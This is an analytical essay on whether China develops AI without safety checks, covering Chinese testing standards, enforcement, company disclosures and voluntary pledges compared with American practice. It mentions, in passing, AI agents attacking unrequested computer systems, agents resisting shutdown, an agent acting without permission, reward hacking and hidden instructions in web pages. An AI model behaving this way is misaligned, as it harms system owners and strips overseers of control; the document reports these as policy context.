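# Claims that rival states build AI without safety checks, and the evidence on state AI programmes and the movement of researchers

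## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

Arguments about regulating artificial intelligence in the United States often assume that a rival state, usually China, is building advanced AI with no safety checks. On this view, restraint at home would slow only the careful country and give its rival the lead. Politicians, company heads and commentators all use some version of this argument, rarely in the same words. The reasoning predates today's AI systems. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the China factor in American AI policy, finds the same worry in earlier debates over privacy rules and breaking up the big technology companies.

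In September 2026 the argument moved to the centre of American politics. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he asked the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed "pacing", which means deliberately slowing work on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time). Developers would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would try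 to get authoritarian countries to join.

Under this plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Beyond that point, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", according to the key passage, which Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, quotes in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that line along with Beijing's angry answer.

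The American government replied within three days. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "China will overlap us" if Washington began to regulate AI, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. On 14 September President Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. The next day Johnson told reporters that there could be no moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China", as Reuters (2026) reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee the same day that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Bessent had already given similar warnings without prompting from Amodei. In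 June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

In these remarks, all three officials said that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but none said that China builds AI without safety checks. Bessent's line about good guys and bad guys would apply even if Chinese and American developers ran identical tests.

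Johnson was also rejecting something Amodei had not proposed, since the essay expressly rules out a halt to training. The real difference is that Amodei thinks the United States can give up some of its lead for the sake of caution, while Johnson treats a government-ordered slowdown as a loss in itself. Johnson's position has an odd gap, because he said that companies should slow down if they want to, yet a voluntary slowdown would reduce the American lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

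### Terms and actors

A safety check is any rule, test, review or technical barrier meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) says that safety depends on the safeguards a developer builds in, how it tests them, how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing inside, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Some of these deal with misuse, such as a criminal asking for help with a cyberattack. Others deal with loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A developer can be good at one and poor at the other, because a filter that refuses questions about nerve agents does not stop a model from deceiving its own engineers.

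Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. This matters for safety because the developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users with some skill can remove its safeguards. Developers outside China also release open models. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent argued to Congress for more open American models as a way to push back against Chinese AI.

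The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is more ambiguous than any of the English terms. It means both "safety" and "security", including political security, the protection of party rule. In an essay summarised by The Korea Times, Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten political, institutional and ideological security as well as critical information infrastructure, and the word *anquan* covers all of these. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated document therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the writer means a model that helps to build a weapon, a model that escapes its operators' control, or a chatbot that criticises the party.

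Readers can easily mistake a censorship rule for a safety rule, or dismiss a real safety concern as censorship. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* mentions a concern that could be dismissed this way. China's national standards body, working with the internet regulator, holds that AI development needs monitoring because the technology may go beyond human control. Amodei would recognise this as a worry about loss of control.

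Four Chinese companies come up often in this debate: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Zhipu (also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models). Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds models and works on AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the internet regulator just mentioned, and companies must register public AI services with the authorities before launch.

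### Five claims in one

The assumption that a rival builds AI unchecked packs together at least five claims:

1. The rival has no safety rules.
2. It has rules, but they guard the regime and not the public.
3. Its companies skip safety testing.
4. A hidden state project runs with no checks.
5. The rival will not slow down if others do.

Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another. Two of them are even incompatible, because a country with no rules cannot also have rules that protect only the regime, yet a speaker can easily shift from one to the other.

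The claim that China has no rules at all is mostly an unspoken premise. Johnson comes close to relying on it, because his warning that China will overtake a regulated America makes most sense if Chinese developers carry no comparable burden. Public law can settle the matter. A single binding rule, in force, that requires a developer to test or withhold a model for safety reasons would refute the claim. The absence of such a rule would support it, and so, more loosely, would rules that no regulator ever applied. Some people who worry about AI start from the opposite premise. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, takes it as obvious that the Chinese state is more than willing to use force against potential harms. His example is the Chinese version of a trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which blurs out smoking, dancing and cleavage, probably, he thinks, because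 somebody censored it in advance to be safe.

His example leads to the complaint that Chinese rules protect the wrong thing. Anthropic, in a policy document on AI leadership in 2028, argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will help determine "whose security it protects", and warns of regimes that use AI for repression and domestic control. The passage concerns authoritarian governments in general, so anyone applying it to Chinese regulation has to look at what the rules require and what the regulator punishes. The complaint is right if the tests a model must pass concern only political speech, but requirements on fraud, weapons, self-harm or loss of control would count against it if they are enforced. Many rules will fit neither description, since a ban on helping to attack a power station, for example, protects both the government and everyone who needs electricity.

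Amodei's word "unpaced" contains a mild form of the charge that Chinese companies skip testing. By his definition, a paced developer takes adequate time to align and safeguard its models and lets outsiders confirm it, so an unpaced one does not. But his sentence suggests a sharper contrast between China and America than the word supports, because he was asking American companies to begin pacing, and Anthropic had only just committed to letting evaluators work inside the company. The useful evidence is what companies publish about their tests, what staff report, and how easily outsiders can get dangerous help from the finished models. A lack of published tests is weak evidence that a company skips them, since it can test without publishing. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, which leaves fewer people to do safety work but is weak evidence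 that none of them do it.

The fear of a hidden state project is harder to attribute to a named person. Qian, who finds the anxiety widespread in Washington and rejects it, puts it as a question: what if China "possesses a secret advantage in AI" that benchmarks miss? A secret advantage doesn't necessarily mean a secret laboratory. Amodei's phrase "CCP-associated projects" could refer to such a laboratory, but it could equally describe a private company with party ties.

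American agencies have made a narrower accusation. On 8 September, according to The Straits Times, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from American models, potentially "with Chinese government awareness". They were describing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is true, officials in Beijing may have known what private companies were doing, but that would not show that the state runs its own laboratory. Heavy copying of American models is also a little hard to reconcile with the idea of a secret Chinese lead.

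Evidence for a hidden project would be physical or human, such as unexplained purchases of chips, data centres with no known customer, researchers who stop publishing, or a defector. If a search found none of these where a large project should leave them, that would count against the project's existence, though less decisively. Proof that the project existed would still not show that it ran without safety checks, since a military laboratory has its own reasons to want systems that obey.

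Bessent has stated the last claim outright. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Commentators including Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agree. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei still calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November follow-up, partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first.

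"Will not slow down" can mean that Beijing would refuse to, or that Chinese laboratories could keep up their pace whatever Beijing wanted. If Beijing refused any limits that outsiders could verify, that would support the first reading; keeping to an agreement under inspection would count against it. The second reading depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead, but disputes this, arguing that Chinese companies gain speed by following close behind American ones. If that is right, Chinese progress should slow when fewer new American models appear.

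Of the five claims, only the claim that the rival will not slow down bears directly on whether restraint at home is pointless, and even then the size of the American lead matters. China might refuse to slow down even if it had thorough safety rules. Hanania raises a similar puzzle when he asks why a state so ready to suppress harms is not already slowing AI research. China might also fall behind because it lacks chips, even if it had no safety rules. So showing that Chinese regulation is stricter than Americans suppose corrects an error but does not yet answer Bessent.

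### No checks, compared with what?

Taken literally, the claim of "no checks" is false if even one company has run one safety test. People who use the phrase usually mean fewer checks than American developers face, or fewer than the danger calls for, and the claim can be true by one of these standards and false by the other.

The American standard is itself uneven. Johnson thought AI companies "can self-regulate", though he also supported independent auditors and transparency. His preferred arrangement would not meet a standard that required a binding national law on frontier models. Mowshowitz grants that the major laboratories test their models before release but doubts that the tests can change what a company does. The failures that prompted Amodei to write were also American. He called the OpenAI incident a warning to the whole industry and acknowledged similar, less severe incidents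 at Anthropic. Both countries may fall short if the standard is whether precautions match the danger. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", and a Chinese company could match it and still be unsafe.

The argument that restraint would put America at a disadvantage depends on how the two countries compare. For someone who only wants to know whether a given model is safe, the developer's nationality is irrelevant.

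Chinese commentators make much the same accusations against the United States. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, accused Washington of weaponising and militarising AI and spoke of "AI for evil". The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", which is the same complaint Bessent makes about China. Ma was speaking to the state-run Global Times, whose article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted only experts who shared the newspaper's line. His words are therefore better evidence of the official view than of what Chinese engineers think.

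A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gives a less guarded view. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the post went viral in September and drew overwhelmingly supportive comments. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone, and he compared lasting control of it by Anthropic to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he keeps working on systems that he expects to make his own skills obsolete because, if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same", and he did not limit this to American companies.

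## What safety rules must AI developers in China follow?

Before launching a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it against a long list of unwanted outputs and register it with the authorities. The claim that China has no safety rules is therefore false. It is harder to say whether the rules guard against the dangers that worry Amodei, since that depends on what the tests contain.

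### From finished model to public launch

The duty to test and register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot. The details of the test are in a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the standard, together with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the drafters are companies whose own services must be tested.

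Once a model is finished, the assessor first checks its training data. The company must have sampled every source, such as a website or a data vendor, before collecting from it, and excluded any source where more than 5 per cent of the content was "illegal and unhealthy". The assessor then samples the training data itself. People check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be clean.

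Next come the questions. Whoever runs the assessment, the company or an outside tester, builds three banks of them and refreshes them every month:

- The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- A bank of at least 500 questions contains requests that the model should turn down. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample.
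- Another bank of at least 500 contains questions that the model should answer, many of them about China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". It may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

The last bank stops a company from passing with a model that goes silent whenever China comes up.

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter the company adds to the finished service, so users may see fewer bad answers. But the mark is an average across all the risks. As written, the standard requires only 20 questions on some types of risk in a bank of 2,000, so a model could give a bad answer to every question about endangering somebody's health, for example, and lose only about one percentage point.

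Once it has its results, the company files with the Cyberspace Administration through the regulator's provincial office. This filing works more like a licence than a notification. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes models that the authorities must approve before release. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), the China analyst Kyle Chan writes that most new public models must pass "a battery of tests". The regulator publishes the names of the services that pass. It counted 346 at the end of March 2025, and the list has grown since.

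Rules in force since September 2025 require a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the files' metadata.

The company's duties continue after launch. The standard requires it to monitor what users type, employ enough staff to watch over the service, handle complaints, and suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. It must also repeat its own safety assessment after every important update. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations within four clicks of the main screen, and guardians must be able to limit how long a child uses the service. If the company finds that the model has produced illegal content, the Interim Measures require it to stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

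### What the filing does not reach

These rules apply only to services offered to the public. The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model, run it internally for months and use it to help develop its successor without filing anything. The rules also do not cover military systems.

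That is a large gap if one shares Amodei's worries, because AI that helps to build better AI is used inside the company. The Chinese procedure checks a product when it is about to enter the market. Apart from requiring developers to filter training data, it has few rules on how capable a model becomes or what its developer does with it before release.

The filing procedure also suits open-weight models poorly, because it covers the company's own chatbot but not the copies that other people modify for their own use. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the Tongji University legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They want a permanent centre to do both. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they say a jump in capabilities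 could change this quickly.

### Which rules bind and which advise

Chinese regulators have added a rule for each new kind of AI product, usually within a year or two of its spread, rather than writing a single AI law.

| In force or published | Instrument | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Registration of algorithms that can sway opinion; users may switch off personalised feeds | Binding |
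| January 2023 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" | Labels for synthetic media, identity checks on users | Binding |
| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Security assessment and filing of public services | Binding |
| September 2025 | Labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels | Binding |
| November 2025 | Standard GB/T 45654 | Test questions and pass marks | Recommended, but used in filing |
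| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Higher penalties; a general clause on AI risk | Binding |
| July 2026 | Rules on human-like services | Companion chatbots, emotional dependence, self-harm | Binding |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Catalogue of risks, including loss of control | Advisory |

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so companies are not legally required to follow it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, so a company that ignores it puts its launch at risk.

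The Governance Framework is guidance from TC260, the main standards body for AI safety, and developers who disregard it are not fined. Yet it is the document that addresses the worst dangers. NDTV notes that the September 2026 update echoes some of Silicon Valley's fears about self-improving AI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, writes that the update responds to recent incidents, including AI agents that resisted attempts to shut them down, in an article published in Arabic, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"). She also discusses a report on frontier AI risk from the same month, linked to the Cyberspace Administration. The report covers risks ranging from attacks on power and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it recommends assessing systems before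 deployment. Sacks thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo.

A comprehensive AI law might make some of this advice mandatory. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China judged it unclear whether or when such a law would come. Two groups of legal scholars have been preparing drafts and proposals for years, and both have recently added measures on extreme risks. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophes caused by technical loss of control, and would extend this duty to AI agents. The scholars' texts have no legal force. A draft cybercrime law mentioned by NDTV may be closer to enactment. It would require companies to monitor their models and prevent their use in writing malicious code for cyberattacks.

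### Do the tests protect the public or the party?

The usual objection to these rules is that Chinese "safety" means censorship. Part of the difficulty is that the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements", but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. The standard's list of 31 risks is a better guide to what it covers than either title.

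The standard lists eight violations of "socialist core values". Three are plainly political: incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the "national image", and separatism or the undermining of social stability. Another three are terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, which many democracies restrict in some form. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything else that the law prohibits, are broad enough for officials to apply to political speech.

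The remaining 23 concern ordinary harms to people and businesses. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by sex, age or health. Five are commercial, such as theft of trade secrets. Seven cover harm to other people's health, reputation, privacy and similar interests. The last two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

None of the 31 risks listed in the standard is about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A tester could file a question about nerve gas under terrorism or danger to health, but the standard does not require such a question. NDTV reports that no Chinese law requires testing whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

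Most of the listed risks concern consumer harm and few concern politics, but the rules give the political risks more weight. Each risk in the "socialist core values" group needs at least 200 entries in the library of forbidden keywords, each kind of discrimination needs 100, and the other 14 risks need none. The bank of questions that a model must refuse has to cover only the first two groups, so a company can pass without showing that its chatbot refuses a request to steal someone's personal data. Officials may also care about only part of the list. Sacks disputes the view that China protects only the party, but still thinks the main purpose of the state's review is to check whether models obey the content controls.

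The party also wants chatbots to guide public opinion, as well as stay silent on some subjects. For *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested models from ten companies. They found none wholly free of what the party calls "information guidance", the shaping of opinion through the choice of what people are told. Some of the models were foreign products built on Chinese ones. Because a chatbot must answer the bank of questions, a company cannot pass by blocking every mention of Chinese history, and its model has to give acceptable answers on the subject.

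The objection that these rules serve political control is about half right. Political control is a central purpose of the binding rules, and probably the one that officials check most carefully. But the rules also protect the public, for example teenagers from manipulative companion apps and patients from bad medical answers, even though the ruling party also gains from public calm. The binding tests do not cover catastrophic risks.

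State bodies have begun to test for frontier risks, but developers are not required to pass. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, issued a new version of its safety benchmark that added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. In 2025 the academy had cut its published results to two topics, made-up answers and the security of coding models. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting he called for early work on frontier risks, though the committee's priorities for the year were more immediate matters such as agents, data protection and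 human-like services.

### How the security minister ranks the risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own ranking in the magazine 《中国网信》 (roughly, "China Cyberspace") on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 金融界, reproduces most of the wording.

The first risk Chen lists is to political security. He fears that hostile forces will use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The second is cyberattack, and he cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking is becoming automated. The third is espionage and leaks, including by Chinese users who paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots. The fourth is foreign technological monopoly, by which he evidently means American export controls. The fifth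 is disruption of social governance, and the sixth is a change in the nature of warfare.

The six headings include neither loss of control nor biological weapons. The list does not necessarily represent the whole government's view, because Chen's ministry is responsible for political security and counter-espionage, and the report linked to the Cyberspace Administration that same month gave loss of control a prominent place. Chan looks at policy more broadly but ranks the risks similarly. He thinks Chinese policymakers worry mostly about political and social risks, and he sees only "some, limited signs" that they are taking large-scale threats more seriously. He writes that Chinese AI companies believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and that officials seem to agree.

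Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and asks for more research into chips and software, along with a platform for supervising AI safety, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a summary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He does not propose slowing anything down. Before Chen's essay, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had observed in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological advancement. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official documents, similarly writes in his introduction to Chen's essay, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), that despite these concerns China plans to advance on every AI front, through a national programme called "AI Plus" that spreads the technology through industry,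 science and government.

The Chinese government can control AI and still develop it quickly more easily than it might seem, because checking what chatbots tell the public takes laboratories fairly little research time. A rule requiring companies to hold back dangerous models would force a harder choice between control and speed, but the government has not yet introduced one.

### Enforcement

The Interim Measures rely on older statutes for most of their penalties. For breaches those statutes do not cover, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the amended Cybersecurity Law raised penalties from January 2026. The largest fine is now 10 million yuan, about 1.4 million dollars, for breaches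 with especially grave results, such as knocking out the main functions of critical infrastructure. That is a small sum for a big technology company, and losing permission to operate would hurt it far more.

The regulator does act against many small operators. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The regulator's own totals don't distinguish dangerous products from those that had only failed to complete the required paperwork.

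The rules on human-like services offer better evidence that large companies take regulation seriously, because the evidence comes from the companies themselves. When Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology firms told her they were worried about complying. Some quickly removed their AI agents from app stores. These rules are hard to describe as censorship, because they deal with chatbots that may lead users to self-harm or suicide.

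Courts also put some pressure on developers. Sacks reports that the Supreme People's Court ruled in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury or damage the systems cause.

The authorities have tended to start with warnings when newer risks appear. OpenClaw, an agent tool that can operate a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026, and several agencies responded quickly, almost entirely with advice. AI Safety in China reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged certain versions in February and that the national cybersecurity response team warned in March about hidden instructions in web pages. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which refers to the tool's Chinese nickname, "lobster". TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing and removing the tool.

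None of these cases involved a failure to test for weapons or loss of control, because no rule requires developers to run those tests. CSET's translators also say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the existing standard are, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies.

### What outsiders can know about compliance

The regulator publishes the names of filed services but not their test scores, while the state-backed academy publishes results without naming the systems. A foreign reader can therefore learn that a given chatbot passed, but cannot match the academy's results to specific products.

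In many countries, journalists, campaigners and lawyers would fill part of the gap. Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026) that the Chinese government has crushed independent groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers, and that no investigative press is left that can openly challenge both the state and the big companies. Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later a proposed national cyber-identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. The authorities have also censored articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world.

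Wang grants that people can complain about scams and lost jobs, particularly if they present the complaint as a matter of responsible governance. An engineer who found that his company had faked its safety assessment would be in a much weaker position, with no independent newspaper or advocacy group to turn to. There would probably be no outside monitor in the building to notice either. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. It relies on developers' duties, state standards, security assessments and outside testing.

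It is easy to check from abroad whether Chinese chatbots follow the political rules. Anyone can ask one about Tiananmen Square, and Wang notes that tests of the major models have found systematic limits on such subjects, so these rules evidently work. It is much harder to find out whether a company filtered its training data properly or repeated its assessment after an update. Foreigners therefore know most about the political rules, which probably makes Chinese regulation look more like pure censorship than it is.

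The same secrecy makes a lack of scandals less reassuring. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, believes that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning much more regulation. But in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she judges from China's handling of COVID-19 that, after a major security incident involving open-weight models, the government would shut outsiders out rather than share what had happened. If she is right, an accident on the scale of OpenAI's could already have happened in a Chinese laboratory without the outside world hearing of it, though this is not evidence that one has.

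## What safety testing do Chinese companies do, and how does it compare with American practice?

China's compulsory tests don't cover weapons or loss of control, so any Chinese company that tests for these dangers does so voluntarily. The big Chinese developers publish almost nothing about such tests, but there is some evidence that at least two, Zhipu and DeepSeek, run them. American companies publish much more, though in 2026 several loosened their safety promises and two lost control of their own agents.

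### Who has tested what

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index uses public documents and survey answers on nine developers, gathered up to 3 June 2026. Part of it records whether each company checked its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or deceiving its operators.

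Zhipu says that the version of GLM-5 it released had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but it gives no details of them. Its technical report includes a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, because Zhipu reported the score as a measure of ability. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to judge how dangerous its models are. Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

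Zhipu was more careful with its next big release, GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. The model found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Zhipu almost certainly measured the model's hacking ability before making that decision, so this is the best evidence that a Chinese company has tested for a serious danger and acted on the result. But a delay gives only temporary protection, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modify the model once the weights were public.

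The institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, and no mention of outside testing before release. But its reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their instructions. They also noted that the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team work on safety, and they thought the company had properly handled an incident in which an Alibaba agent took actions without permission.

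DeepSeek's entries for its V4 model are blank in every category of dangerous capability. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek tests its models internally for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattack, but does not publish the results. The report relies on one anonymous source, which is weak evidence, and it predates V4. DeepSeek has published other safety work. The supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1 compares that model with others on standard safety benchmarks. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure used to train it.

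The index leaves out Moonshot. This is a serious gap, because Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says Moonshot's Kimi K3 can compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. Concordia AI reported in October that Kimi had curbed offensive cyber use, but a company can add such a safeguard against misuse without having measured how dangerous its model is.

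ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) mostly describes work on finding, generating and cleaning training data, so the department may do less safety testing than its name suggests.

According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 but did not name most of them in its results.

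### No testing, or no published testing?

The evidence does not show that Chinese companies skip safety testing. They must put every public chatbot through content tests, Zhipu evidently measures hacking ability, and DeepSeek reportedly tests for more than hacking. It is unclear whether Alibaba and Moonshot look for catastrophic risks. However, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu released their flagship models without publishing the kind of dangerous-capability results that leading American developers publish. The Future of Life Institute warns that its own method makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

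Chinese companies may also have less reason to publish because they deal mainly with their regulator, whereas American developers make voluntary promises in public and then have to show that they have kept them. The institute suggests that dealing mainly with a regulator partly explains why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments.

Even so, a secret test is much less useful to outsiders, who cannot tell whether it was hard enough to reveal a danger or whether the company released the model despite a bad result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model for help with known weapons. The company concluded that it could not be confident the model was below its first danger threshold, and kept the stronger protections in place. This gives readers a judgement they can dispute, which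 they do not have for GLM-5.

A shortage of computing power may also affect safety testing at Chinese laboratories, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Testing an agent properly can mean running it for hours on hundreds of tasks, and a company short of chips may prefer to use them for training.

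### What the companies promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would find a model's risks intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

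At least 12 companies worldwide had a safety framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had none in June 2026, so the company had broken the central promise it made in Seoul. The French developer Mistral had made the same promise and had no framework either.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made a similar pledge in China. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article in the state-run China Daily, describes the pledge as voluntary and coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks on them, protect data and be open about what their models can do.

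Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in this "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) was more sceptical, arguing that the party's aim of using AI to build national strength constrains what a Chinese company can do on its own, whatever it has signed.

The pledge has had little visible effect. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework a year and a half later, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of commitments led by the alliance, on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. These pledges are evidence that Chinese companies know what good practice is, but only weak evidence that they follow it.

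### Yellow lines and red lines

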